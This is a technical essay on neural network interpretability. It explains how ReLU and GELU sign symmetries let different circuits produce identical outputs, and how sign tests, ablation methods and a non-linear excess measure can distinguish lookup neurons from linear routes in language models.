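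Different circuits can give the same output because half of what a ReLU neuron computes is linear: $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \tfrac{1}{2}z + \tfrac{1}{2}|z|$. Reversing the key changes the sign of the first term but not the second, so a linear route can make up the difference. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) uses this split to work out which one-hidden-layer networks can be converted into one another by such changes. These networks have the same linear remainder, and their outputs bend in the same places by the same amounts, but their neurons can be active on opposite sides of a bend. For example, the lookup and flipped circuits bend by the same amount along the line $a+b=1$, with their neurons active on opposite sides of it.

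The cancelling circuit and the lookup circuit compute different functions that agree on the four inputs in the table. The cancelling circuit computes $a-\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)$, which equals the smaller of $a$ and $b$. At $a=b=0.5$ it gives 0.5, while the lookup circuit gives $\mathrm{ReLU}(0)=0$. Ordinary text either contains a name or doesn't, so testing this case requires finding the directions in the residual stream that represent the two names and scaling both to half strength. If "basketball" keeps half of its extra score, the model probably uses a cancelling circuit. The test depends on having found the right directions, and it puts the model in a state that may never have occurred in training.

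With $z=a-b$, the sign identity also gives $a-\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b) = b-\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a)$, so the cancelling circuit has the same output as its counterpart with the names swapped. Both outputs equal the smaller of $a$ and $b$, so an experimenter who finds this output still does not know whether the linear route starts from "Michael" or from "Jordan".

Training can produce networks that give the same outputs on a task's inputs but differ on other inputs. Theiss and colleagues trained two-neuron ReLU networks on XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They obtained six distinct solutions from different random starting weights. These fall into two families that both solve XOR but compute different functions between the four input pairs, as the lookup and cancelling circuits do for AND.

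The sign identity does not depend on the sharp corner in ReLU. GPT-2 uses GELU, which multiplies $z$ by $\Phi(z)$, the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. Because $\Phi(z)+\Phi(-z)=1$,

$$\mathrm{GELU}(z)-\mathrm{GELU}(-z) = z\,\Phi(z)+z\,\Phi(-z) = z$$

Swish (SiLU) multiplies $z$ by the logistic function $1/(1+e^{-z})$, whose values at $z$ and $-z$ also add up to 1, so the same derivation works. With GELU, the lookup circuit gives about 0.84 for Michael Jordan, 0 for either name alone and −0.16 for neither. This is only roughly an AND, but the flipped circuit gives exactly the same outputs, for example $1+\mathrm{GELU}(-1) \approx 0.84$ for Michael Jordan.

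More generally, Martinelli, Şimşek and colleagues (2023) explain in *Expand-and-Cluster* that the flip works for any activation function that is the sum of a linear function and an even one, meaning a function with the same value at $z$ and $-z$. Leaky ReLU and softplus also qualify, but Mish does not, although its shape is similar to Swish's. $\mathrm{Mish}(z)-\mathrm{Mish}(-z)$ is about 1.17 at $z=1$ and about 3.13 at $z=3$, so it is not proportional to $z$ and no linear route can supply it.

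### What can carry the linear part in a transformer

The flipped circuit needs components that together add $a+b-1$ to the score for "basketball". The direct path from the embedding to the unembedding can supply $b$, because it can raise that score whenever the current token is "Jordan". An attention head that reads the previous token can supply $a$. The constant $-1$ can come from a layer's bias.

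The attention head counts as a linear route only if the weight it gives to "Michael" does not depend on the surname. If the head attends to "Michael" only when the current token is "Jordan", the attention pattern computes the AND, and the model needs no neuron for this.

Neurons can also carry the linear part. If a neuron's pre-activation is positive on every relevant text, ReLU passes it on unchanged, so the neuron is linear on those texts. A pair of neurons with opposite keys and opposite values is linear on all texts. Martinelli and colleagues describe how this happens when an oversized "student" network learns to imitate a smaller "teacher" network. A student that imitates the teacher perfectly must contain each teacher neuron at least once, but possibly with the key reversed. In that case, a group of other neurons whose non-linear parts cancel adds the missing linear term. In students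 that imitate almost perfectly, some neurons also have thresholds outside the range of the inputs, so they never switch between on and off. The paper's numerical example from a trained student that uses softplus suggests that ordinary training finds such arrangements, at least in small networks.

In a real transformer, normalisation usually makes the match between a lookup circuit and a flipped circuit approximate. A neuron reads the stream after the model has divided it by its scale $s$, which varies from text to text. The lookup neuron therefore computes $\mathrm{ReLU}((a+b)/s-1)$. The direct path does not go through this division, so a flipped circuit that relies on it computes

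$$(a+b-1) + \mathrm{ReLU}\big(1-(a+b)/s\big)$$

The two circuits give the same output when $s=1$. When $s=1.25$, the lookup circuit gives 0.6 for Michael Jordan and the flipped circuit gives 1. For either name alone, the lookup circuit gives 0 and the flipped circuit gives 0.2. The gap is always $(a+b)(1-1/s)$, so it stays small if the scale hardly changes across the texts in question. If always-on neurons in the same layer supply the linear term, there is no gap, because they read the same normalised stream.

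In principle, a researcher could use this gap for a behavioural test by changing the scale without changing the names and watching the score. But to interpret the result, they would have to know how strongly each circuit should respond at each scale, which requires knowing most of the weights.

### What outputs reveal about weights

Mathematicians have studied the more general question of how much the weights of two ReLU networks can differ if the networks compute the same function. Reordering the neurons in a layer never changes the function, and neither does multiplying a neuron's key and bias by a positive number and dividing its value by the same number.

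Apart from these changes, a network's function often determines its weights. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (Rolnick and Körding, 2019) presents an algorithm that recovers the weights by querying the network. A ReLU network's output is piecewise linear and bends where a neuron switches on or off. The algorithm searches along random lines for these bends and fits a flat boundary to each. For a first-layer neuron, the boundary is the set of inputs where $k \cdot x + b = 0$, and its equation gives the key $k$ and the bias $b$ up to scale and sign. The algorithm then finds the sign by measuring how the boundaries of next-layer neurons bend where they cross this one.

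This step works because the networks in the paper have no path around a layer. The next layer receives a sum over only the active neurons, so you can tell from its input which side of the boundary each neuron is active on. In a transformer, however, the residual stream carries information around every MLP layer. Adding an unknown linear route to the sum can make the sign ambiguous again, as it is for the lookup and flipped circuits.

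For some ReLU networks, reordering neurons and positively rescaling their weights are the only weight changes that preserve the function. Rolnick and Körding cite a proof by Phuong and Lampert that such networks exist for every architecture. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) gives conditions under which two networks with the same layer sizes and the same function must have the same weights, up to these two changes. Neither change can reverse a key, so under these conditions the function determines which inputs switch each neuron on.

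Some networks fall outside the theorems because of the sign identity. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, shows that for one hidden layer this identity is the only source of further symmetry, apart from a few immediate ones. In one of the paper's examples, the two functions

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1-1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_2-1)-6$$

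$$\mathrm{ReLU}(2-x_1-x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2+1)-10$$

are equal everywhere. At $x_1=x_2=3$, both give −2, but only the first neuron is active in the first network and only the other two are active in the second. The second network reverses all three keys. The linear terms that this introduces cancel, except for a constant that the last number absorbs, so the reversal needs no linear route. According to *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026), the example shows that two conditions are not sufficient for identifying a network. One of them is the assumption, which Rolnick and Körding rely on, that the output bends at every boundary.

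The cancellation has to be exact, and Ramakrishnan proves that an arbitrarily small change to the weights is always enough to reach a network with only the two harmless symmetries. Further symmetries seem more common in deeper networks. In experiments on randomly initialised networks, Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, estimated that the probability of having no further symmetries falls towards 0 as depth increases and rises towards 1 as width and input dimension increase. Large language models are both deep and wide, and they have residual connections, so we can't tell from these experiments how likely they are to have further symmetries.

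Two networks can also compute the same function with different numbers of layers. For example, if $a$ and $b$ lie between 0 and 1, the lookup circuit gives the same result as

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-a)-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-b)\big)$$

Here, one neuron in an earlier layer detects that "Michael" is missing and another detects that "Jordan" is missing. A later neuron is active unless either of them suppresses it. The later neuron is still a lookup neuron, but its key responds to the outputs of the earlier neurons, so its weights would not match the directions for the names.

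*Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (Zhang and Bölcskei, 2026) characterises all such equivalences for inputs between 0 and 1. It translates each network into a formula of many-valued logic, where statements can be partly true. Apart from degenerate cases, two networks compute the same function exactly when the axioms of that logic can turn one formula into the other. The logic's standard AND is $\max(0, a+b-1)$, and one of its axioms is that the two ways of computing the smaller of $a$ and $b$ agree.

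These results concern what one can learn from a model's outputs alone. Interpretability researchers usually have the weights and can record any neuron, so they can distinguish a lookup neuron from a flipped one directly. They need to check the weights or activations because, by the theorems, a perfect match between a model's outputs and a lookup table is no evidence about the neuron's sign.

### Rules that several neurons compute together

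The circuits for Michael Jordan require the model to store something about the names. A model can also compute an answer by a rule that no single neuron contains. The neurons in such a circuit still have keys and values, and each may respond to a recognisable pattern.

A well-studied example is modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, as a clock does with hours. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies one-layer transformers that learned to do this with 59 as the fixed number. The main model has 512 neurons, too few to use a separate one for each of the 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible pairs of numbers.

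The model represents each number $n$ by the angle $kn$ on a circle, where $k$ is chosen so that numbers 59 apart have the same angle. Attention averages the points for the two numbers $m$ and $n$, and the average lies along the direction with angle $s = k(m+n)/2$, or directly opposite. Each neuron $i$ has its own phase $\phi_i$. Its activation is proportional to $\mathrm{ReLU}(\cos(s+\phi_i))$, and it adds to each candidate answer $c$ a score proportional to $\cos(kc+2\phi_i)$. Summing over many neurons approximates an integral:

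$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(s+\phi)\big)\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos\big(k(m+n-c)\big)$$

The right side is largest when $c$ is the correct answer. Each neuron supplies one rectangle under the curve, with a width that depends on its weights and a height that depends on its phase. The full score also contains a factor that depends on $m-n$ but is the same for every candidate answer.

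The weights support this account. For most neurons, a single frequency explains more than 96% of the variance in the pre-activation, and the output phase is almost exactly twice the input phase. Yip and colleagues also used the integral to bound the model's error without running it on every input, and found the same structure in 150 other transformers.

A neuron in this model is active for about half of all sums and promotes a broad wave of answers, so it doesn't store any particular sum. Ablating it removes one rectangle among many. The sign identity also appears here. Moving a neuron's phase by half a circle reverses its key but leaves its value unchanged, because the output phase moves by a full circle. Yip and colleagues split ReLU into a linear half and an absolute-value half and show that the linear half integrates to zero, so the network can contain neurons of either sign without needing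 a linear route to compensate.

In their workshop paper *ReLU MLPs Can Compute Numerical Integration*, Yip, Agrawal and Gross (2024) say that the same result overturns the idea that neurons are mere on-off switches that test for features. It does refute that idea as a claim about all neurons. But the model was tiny, its attention was constant, and its task has an exact rule, so the result gives little evidence about how often language models work this way.

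Language models seem to do ordinary arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", as Nikankin and colleagues (2025) proposed. Each neuron responds to a simple property of the numbers or of the result, such as a range, a remainder or a pattern of digits. Suppose one neuron adds 1 to the score of every number from 80 to 89 when the sum lies in that range, and another adds 1 to the score of every number ending in 1 when the sum ends in 1. For 42 + 39, the answer 81 then gets a score of 2 and every other number gets at most 1. Each neuron does look something up, but it stores a rule of thumb about many sums, and no neuron stores the answer to 42 + 39.

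Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, looked for these neurons in three Llama-3 models, using the same problems written as equations, Python code and word problems. They found a compact set of neurons common to all three formats. When a model solved a problem in one format but not in another, they copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run to the failed one. This corrected most of the errors, including more than 97% of those in addition and subtraction. The result shows that these neurons carry information about the answer, but does not by itself show that they reach it by rules of thumb, since copying the output of a lookup would also correct the error. The evidence for the rules comes mostly from labelling each neuron by the inputs that activate it most, a method that has the same weaknesses here as elsewhere.

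Whether a model could plausibly compute an answer by rule instead of looking it up depends on the task. No rule derives "basketball" from the names "Michael" and "Jordan", so a model that gets thousands of athletes' sports right must have stored the associations somewhere. For arithmetic, a rule can solve problems that never appeared in training, unlike a table of stored sums. Many factual questions fall in between. A name often gives clues to a person's nationality or first language, so a model could guess well without having stored anything about that person.

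### How often several explanations fit

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the circuits that give the same output in networks small enough to check every one. They trained an MLP with two hidden layers of three neurons each on XOR and enumerated its circuits, meaning every subnetwork that connects inputs to the output. Of these, 85 solved XOR with the rest of the network removed. For each of the 85, they listed every way of assigning logic gates to the neurons that was consistent with the neurons' activations. They found about 536 per circuit on average, or more than 45,000 in total.

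Another experiment worked in the opposite direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and searching for neurons that carried their intermediate steps. Each candidate was tested by replacing the neurons' activations and checking that the output changed as the algorithm predicted. The search found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. Explanations can therefore conflict even when they pass intervention tests.

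As hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match in the search that began with algorithms, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

These counts probably overstate how many really different explanations there are. A perfect circuit with one harmless extra connection counts as another circuit, and XOR has only four clean inputs, so many circuits can fit them. Networks trained on several tasks at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four tasks, and language models learn far more tasks than that. But the counts also leave out larger circuits, which the search skipped. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.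 Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown whether the problem persists in large language models, but argue that anyone who expects it to disappear has to explain why.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on larger models in *Same behavior, different mechanism*. They compared how many components separate models with equal performance need to carry the answer. They replaced the activations of a set of components with those from a different input and counted how often the output changed to follow that input. The circuit size is the number of components in the smallest set that changes the output this way more than 90% of the time.

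Thirty small recurrent networks trained to track whether a sequence contained an odd number of ones all reached 100% accuracy, but ten needed two hidden units, nineteen needed three and one needed four. Six versions of GPT-2 small scored between 98.9% and 99.8% on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". The original model needed three attention heads, while the other five, which differ from one another only in their random starting weights, needed two each. On recalling the capital of a country, three models from one family all scored at least 99.9%, but the 1.5-billion-parameter model needed two heads and the 0.5- and 3-billion-parameter models needed three.

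Some of these differences are smaller than they look, because a slight change in the success rate of the best small set of components can change the circuit size if the rate crosses the 90% threshold. During the training of one GPT-2 model, the size went from two to three and back at a threshold of 95%. The language-model experiments tested attention heads, not MLP neurons, but they still show that equal accuracy does not imply the same circuit, even on a simple factual question. A lookup neuron in one model is therefore weak evidence that another model answers the same question in the same way.

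He and colleagues also constructed two systems whose outputs, at a chosen delay, depend on their inputs in exactly the same way, so no amount of behavioural data can tell them apart. One is a recurrent network of four noisy units, and the other is a chain in which each unit copies the one before. Recording one internal unit gave odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right system after about 17 trials, and recording all four units reduced this to about four trials.

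This is easier than the problem Méloux and colleagues studied, because the two candidates were known in advance and implied different behavior in the units inside. The same is true of the circuits for Michael Jordan, where the lookup neuron should be on when the text contains "Michael Jordan" and the cancelling and flipped neurons should be off.

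## Checking when the neuron is switched on

Researchers can record a neuron's pre-activation on any input. A ReLU neuron adds its value to the residual stream only when the pre-activation is positive, and it never subtracts its value. So if a ReLU neuron supplies "basketball" after "Michael Jordan", its pre-activation there must be positive. Researchers can also compare the signs across several inputs to see whether the neuron could be doing anything that a linear route could not.

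### The sign argument

Take a set of inputs and a ReLU neuron with key $k$, bias $b$ and value $v$. Suppose the pre-activation is never negative on these inputs. Then ReLU passes it on unchanged, and the neuron adds

$$(k \cdot x + b)\,v = (v k^\top)\,x + b\,v$$

If a ReLU neuron's pre-activation is positive on every input in the set, its output is a fixed matrix applied to the residual stream, plus a fixed vector. One could replace the neuron with that matrix and vector and get the same output on all of those inputs. If the pre-activation is never positive, the neuron adds nothing and could be deleted. So a ReLU neuron does something that a linear route cannot do only if its pre-activation is positive on some of the inputs and negative on others.

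The conclusion depends on the inputs tested. A neuron that stays on throughout a set of sentences about athletes is part of a linear route for those sentences, even if it switches off on computer code.

A change of sign in a neuron's pre-activation is necessary for non-linear work, but not sufficient. Two neurons with opposite keys and opposite values both switch on and off, yet their combined output is linear. *Pruning and Slicing Neural Networks using Formal Verification* (2021) describes single neurons that switch on and off but can still be replaced with a linear unit without harming the network's accuracy.

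The argument comes from work on shrinking neural networks. Kumar (2019), in *Equivalent and Approximate Transformations of Deep Neural Networks*, showed that one can safely remove some ReLU neurons that are always active or always inactive on valid inputs. Serra, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability*, call these neurons stably active and stably inactive. In small handwritten-digit classifiers trained with a penalty that pushes weights towards zero, they could remove about 20% of the neurons without changing the output on any valid input.

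They also point out that two inputs are enough to prove that a neuron switches, one that turns it on and one that turns it off. Proving that it never switches requires covering every valid input, which they do by solving an optimisation problem. But their networks have at most 1,600 hidden neurons, and a language model's valid inputs are all possible texts, so a researcher studying one can only check a sample.

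Dobler and Lemmerich (2025), in *Linearity-based neural network compression*, counted how often each neuron is on across a dataset. They had first looked for neurons that must always be on because of their weights, which requires non-negative weights, bias and inputs, but found none in their 61 trained networks. This weight-based check doesn't work in a transformer because the residual stream contains negative numbers. A neuron that is on in 99% of a sample may still be off on the texts that matter, and treating it as linear is then only an approximation, as *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) notes.

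### The procedure

Applied to a suspected lookup neuron, the argument gives a test with four steps.

1. Collect trigger inputs, near-miss inputs, and inputs that contain no part of the pattern. For "Michael Jordan" these could be names like Michael Phelps, Barbara Jordan and Serena Williams, each in several different sentences, because the pre-activation depends on everything in the stream.
2. Record the pre-activation on each input at the position where the model first has the whole pattern. Here that is the surname, since attention can bring the first name forward but cannot bring the surname back.
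3. Classify the neuron by the signs, as in the table below.
4. Ablate the neuron on the trigger inputs and see whether the answer changes.

| When the pre-activation is positive | What the neuron contributes | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| On every input | A linear function of the stream | Part of a linear route |
| On no input | Nothing | Irrelevant to these inputs |
| On trigger inputs only | Its value, on the triggers | Possible lookup neuron |
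| On other inputs only | Its value, on the other inputs | Something else supplies the answer, and the neuron may correct errors elsewhere |

Real neurons often fall between these classes. A neuron that is on for Michael Jordan and Michael Phelps but off for the other two names probably responds to "Michael". A neuron that is on for nine out of ten sentences about Michael Jordan may be a lookup neuron that something in the tenth sentence switches off. The size of the pre-activation helps in judging this, since values close to zero change sign easily.

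The three circuits from the previous section have these pre-activations:

| Input | Lookup neuron, $a+b-1$ | Cancelling neuron, $a-b$ | Flipped neuron, $1-a-b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Michael Phelps | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Barbara Jordan | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Serena Williams | −1 | 0 | 1 |

Each neuron has a positive and a negative entry, so each may be acting non-linearly. Only the lookup neuron is on for Michael Jordan.

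A test for non-linearity needs the Serena Williams input, which is easy to leave out when comparing the full name only with its near misses. On the other three inputs, the lookup neuron's pre-activation is never negative, so the neuron is linear there. Changing its bias from −1 to −1.5 would make the pre-activation change sign among those inputs (0.5 for Michael Jordan, −0.5 for each near miss), but a linear route that computes $0.5(a+b-1)$ would still match the neuron's output on all three. As in the previous section, a linear route can match any scores on these three inputs, so only the fourth can rule it out.

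### What ablation shows in each circuit

Zero ablation sets the neuron's activation to 0. In the lookup circuit, the score for "basketball" after "Michael Jordan" then falls from 1 to 0. In the cancelling circuit it stays at 1, because the neuron was already off, but the score after "Michael Phelps" becomes 1 because nothing cancels the contribution of "Michael". In the flipped circuit the score after "Michael Jordan" also stays at 1, but the score after "Serena Williams" falls from 0 to −1.

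Each ablation therefore produces one error in four inputs. The average error over the whole set would make all three neurons look equally important, so a study has to report the effect on the trigger inputs separately.

The ablation result also depends on what replaces the neuron's activation. Mean ablation uses the neuron's average activation over a set of inputs, and resample ablation uses its activation on another input. Each neuron has an activation of 1 for one of the four names and 0 for the others, so its average is 0.25 if the names are equally likely.

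| Replacement activation on "Michael Jordan" | Lookup circuit | Cancelling circuit | Flipped circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Zero | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean over the four names | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| Activation on "Michael Phelps" | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Activation on "Serena Williams" | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Mean ablation changes the score in all three circuits, although two of the neurons were off and adding nothing on this input. Ablation turns these two on, which makes the cancelling neuron look like a weak contributor to "basketball" and the flipped neuron look like it suppresses "basketball". Resampling from "Michael Phelps" is worse because it turns on the cancelling neuron and gives exactly the same result for that circuit as for the lookup circuit.

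Many researchers still prefer mean and resample ablation to zero ablation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value for a component, and there is no reason to expect it to be neutral. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), zero ablation can push a model far outside its usual range of activations, whereas mean and resample ablation remove only the information that varies across the chosen inputs. This helps researchers study one task while leaving, say, generic grammar processing intact.

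These arguments against zero ablation are good ones for attention heads and whole layers, whose outputs are hardly ever zero. They are weaker for a ReLU neuron, which outputs zero whenever it is off, and a lookup neuron is off on nearly all text. Zero ablation measures what the neuron added on this input. Mean ablation measures how far its activation was from the average, so the result depends on which text is used to compute that average. Over ordinary text, where almost no passage mentions either name, the lookup neuron's mean is close to 0 and the two methods agree. The flipped neuron's mean is close to 1, so mean ablation would raise the score for "basketball" after "Michael Jordan" to almost 2 and barely change the score on ordinary text, even though the neuron is active there.

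Mean ablation is the better choice for a neuron that is always on. If a neuron's activation is 5.0 on near misses and 5.2 on triggers, zero ablation removes all 5.2, including a large constant that later layers may rely on. This can cause severe damage that has nothing to do with Michael Jordan. Mean ablation sets the activation to 5.0 instead, which removes only the 0.2 specific to the trigger. Recording the sign of the activation on both kinds of prompt before ablating shows whether the neuron is on for both.

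*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) describes another option, replacing the activation with the constant that does the least damage to the model's predictions. This doesn't help with the three circuits. With damage measured by squared error over the four names, the best constant is 0.25 in every circuit, the same as the mean.

In trained models, the choice between mean and zero ablation can make a large difference. In a series of posts on how a Pythia model recalls which sport an athlete plays, a Google DeepMind team found a neuron that is more active on baseball players than on other athletes. Replacing the neuron's activation with its mean raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. Replacing it with zero raised the loss to 0.559, an increase more than three times as large. Mean ablation leaves the neuron partly on if the mean comes from a set with many baseball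 players.

*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares zero and mean ablation across several models by ablating the 1% of units most closely tied to a grammatical phenomenon. The drops in accuracy from the two methods were almost perfectly correlated for Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral (0.988 to 0.999), but the correlation for GPT-2 was only 0.541. In the models with high correlations, mean activations are very close to zero, so the two interventions are nearly the same. In GPT-2, mean activations are often well away from zero, so results that rely on only one kind of ablation are more suspect.

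### The non-linear excess

The sign test works on one neuron at a time. To find out whether a conjunction exists anywhere in the model, and where it first appears, the Google DeepMind team used a quantity they call the non-linear excess. For any number $f$ that the model computes, such as a token's score or a neuron's activation, it is

$$\mathrm{excess}(f) = f(\text{both}) - f(\text{first only}) - f(\text{second only}) + f(\text{neither})$$

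If $f$ is linear in the two names, so that $f = pa + qb + r$, the excess is $(p+q+r) - (p+r) - (q+r) + r = 0$. For a logical AND it is $1-0-0+0 = 1$, and for a logical OR it is $1-1-1+0 = -1$. The last term is needed because neurons generally have an average activation far from zero. Without it, a number that was always 5 would seem to have an excess of −5.

In practice, the terms for "neither" and the single matches are averages. The team pooled about 100 first names and 100 surnames of athletes, which gave roughly 10,000 combinations for "neither" and about 100 for each single match. The full name is only one combination, so anything peculiar to that name directly affects the excess.

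The post credits the idea to forthcoming work by Lovis Heindrich and Lucia Quirke, probably *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues, 2023). That paper describes late-layer neurons that recognise and continue common German phrases, but only if a separate neuron that detects German text is active. Such a neuron responds to a phrase and a language together, which an excess would reveal. Measuring an interaction by its departure from additivity is an older idea. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) uses a similar difference to measure how pairs of components interact inside an MLP layer of GPT-2.

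All three circuits for Michael Jordan give the same four scores for "basketball", so each has an excess of 1. Measuring the neuron's own contribution doesn't separate them either, because the linear routes have no excess and the neuron has to supply all of it. Across Michael Jordan, Michael Phelps, Barbara Jordan and Serena Williams, the lookup neuron adds 1, 0, 0, 0 to the score, the cancelling neuron adds 0, −1, 0, 0, and the flipped neuron adds 0, 0, 0, 1. Each has an excess of 1; for the cancelling neuron, the calculation is $0-(-1)-0+0 = 1$. An excess shows that the model has computed a conjunction and that this neuron takes part. Whether the neuron does so by looking up the name depends on the sign of its pre-activation on the trigger.

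The excess is more informative when compared before and after the activation function. In each of the three circuits, the pre-activation is linear in the names, so its excess is 0. The excess appears only after ReLU, so the neuron itself has computed the conjunction.

Suppose an earlier layer has written a direction $c$ into the stream, with $c = 1$ for Michael Jordan and 0 for everyone else. A neuron that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(2c)$ and promotes "basketball" is on only for Michael Jordan, and ablating it lowers the "basketball" score there. It passes both checks, but it is a signal-boosting neuron. The excess is 2 both before and after the ReLU, so the ReLU has added nothing. The lookup happened in an earlier layer, or possibly in an attention pattern.

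A neuron can also receive part of the excess from its input and compute the rest. If its pre-activation is $a+b+c-1$, the four values are 2, 0, 0 and −1, with an excess of 1. ReLU turns the −1 into 0, which raises the excess to 2. Half of the final excess was already in the pre-activation, and ReLU added the other half.

In real models, the excess can increase even when a neuron stays off in every case. For example, a neuron with pre-activations of −3 for the full name and −1 for each of the other three cases has an excess of −2. ReLU turns all four numbers into 0, which raises the excess to 0. The DeepMind team found many neurons like this. To avoid counting them, they treated a negative excess before the activation function as zero and kept only neurons whose excess increased. They also say the experiment involved many such subjective choices, though the results seemed robust to them.

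Normalisation can also create an excess before the activation function. If each name adds 1 to a neuron's pre-activation but the full name makes the residual stream 1.25 times as large, the pre-activation is $2/1.25 = 1.6$ instead of 2. That is an excess of −0.4, although no component has computed anything about the combination. A small excess before the activation function is therefore weak evidence of an earlier lookup.

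### How much of a real MLP is linear

If neurons in trained models seldom did non-linear work, most suspected lookups would probably be linear routes. In *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, Balogh (2026) measured how much non-linear work whole MLP layers do. He recorded each layer's inputs and outputs on 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text and fitted the linear map that best predicts the outputs from the inputs. Then he replaced the layer with that map and measured the rise in perplexity, a measure of prediction error.

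| Model | Cheapest layer to replace | Most expensive layer to replace |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium (345M parameters) | +1.6% | +12.3% |
| GPT-2 Large (774M) | +0.38% | +3.7% |
| Pythia-160M | +8.6% | +118% |
| Pythia-2.8B | +1.9% | +513% |

Most MLP layers in GPT-2 can be replaced with linear maps and work almost as well. In Pythia, this fails badly for some layers, including the first layer of the 2.8-billion-parameter model. Balogh trained a simple classifier to decide at each position whether to use the linear map or the original layer. In GPT-2 Medium, it sent 25–56% of positions to the linear map, depending on the layer, while raising perplexity by less than 1%.

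The neurons in these layers may still switch on and off often. As the previous section showed, half of what a ReLU neuron computes is linear. If its pre-activation follows a bell curve centred on zero, the neuron is off half the time, yet the best linear formula accounts for about 73% of the variance in its activation. A layer of thousands of such neurons can look close to linear while every neuron keeps switching.

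Perplexity is also an average over all tokens, and some tokens need the non-linearity much more than others. In Balogh's data for layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, using the linear map raises the loss by 0.003 at the median position and by 0.45 at the 95th percentile. If a model stores a fact about one athlete, it uses that fact on a tiny fraction of text, and losing it would hardly change the average. The model could therefore contain thousands of real lookups even though linear replacements barely raise perplexity.

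Removing the non-linearity from twelve middle layers of GPT-2 Medium at once raised perplexity by 246%, far more than the sum of the increases from removing it one layer at a time. The other layers probably compensate when only one is changed. The models tested were also small by current standards, with at most 2.8 billion parameters.

Another of Balogh's results fits the idea that MLP layers respond to combinations. Balogh listed the tokens for which the linear map did worst on one set of Wikipedia articles and checked them on other articles. The correlation between the two sets was 0.04, and on fiction it was −0.06. So the token alone does not determine whether the model needs the non-linearity, as one would expect if "Jordan" needs it after some first names and not after others. But these measurements are noisy, and Balogh's classifiers predicted when the model needs the non-linearity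 only slightly better than chance, even when given the whole stream.

Balogh (2026), in *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, counted a neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 Small as on if its activation exceeded 0.1. Seven neurons are on for most tokens that a linear map handles well and mostly off for the 5% of tokens that it handles worst. Neuron 2123 does the reverse. It is on for 0.5% of tokens when all seven are on and for 94.7% when all seven are off. Removing the whole layer raises perplexity by 10.1% when all seven are on and by 43.3% when all seven are off.

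Balogh concludes that neuron 2123 indicates when the layer matters but isn't the cause. Setting its activation to zero changed perplexity by less than 0.1%, and forcing it on had no measurable effect. Its signs alone suggest that it switches on when the layer does special processing, which is why ablation has to follow the sign test. The neuron's seven counterparts are on by default and off in special cases, like a flipped neuron, but this pattern alone doesn't show that a linear route depends on them.

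Balogh's figures for mutual exclusivity are weaker evidence than they look. He reports that neuron 2123 and each of the seven are 93–98% mutually exclusive, meaning that of the tokens that turn on at least one of the pair, 93–98% turn on only one. Neuron 2123 is on for 11% of tokens, and one of the seven is on for 78%. Two unrelated neurons with those rates would be about 89% mutually exclusive. In a control, 220 of 1,000 randomly chosen sets of neurons were more exclusive than the real set. The relationship between neuron 2123's activity and how many of the seven are on is more convincing, since none of the 1,000 random sets showed one nearly as strong.

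Balogh did not find the pattern in GPT-2 Medium or GPT-2 Large. He tested the same neuron numbers there, but those numbers refer to unrelated neurons in each model, so the result is weak evidence that the larger models lack the pattern. He also raises the possibility that sharp switching is a feature of small layers, which have too few neurons for anything smoother.

### What GELU does to the test

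GPT-2 and Pythia use GELU, which has no sharp boundary between on and off. *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (Hendrycks, 2016) explains that GELU weights its input by its value, whereas ReLU gates it by sign. GELU is close to ReLU when the pre-activation is far from zero (it outputs 2.996 at 3 and −0.004 at −3), but it curves in between and gives small negative outputs for negative pre-activations. The lowest output is about −0.17, at a pre-activation of about −0.75, so a neuron that is nominally off can subtract a little of its value vector.

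Replacing ReLU with GELU makes little difference for the three circuits. After "Michael Jordan", zero ablation lowers the lookup circuit's score from 0.84 to 0. It raises the flipped circuit's score from 0.84 to 1, because it removes the neuron's small negative output. A researcher could still tell the circuits apart easily, although the "off" neuron now has a measurable effect.

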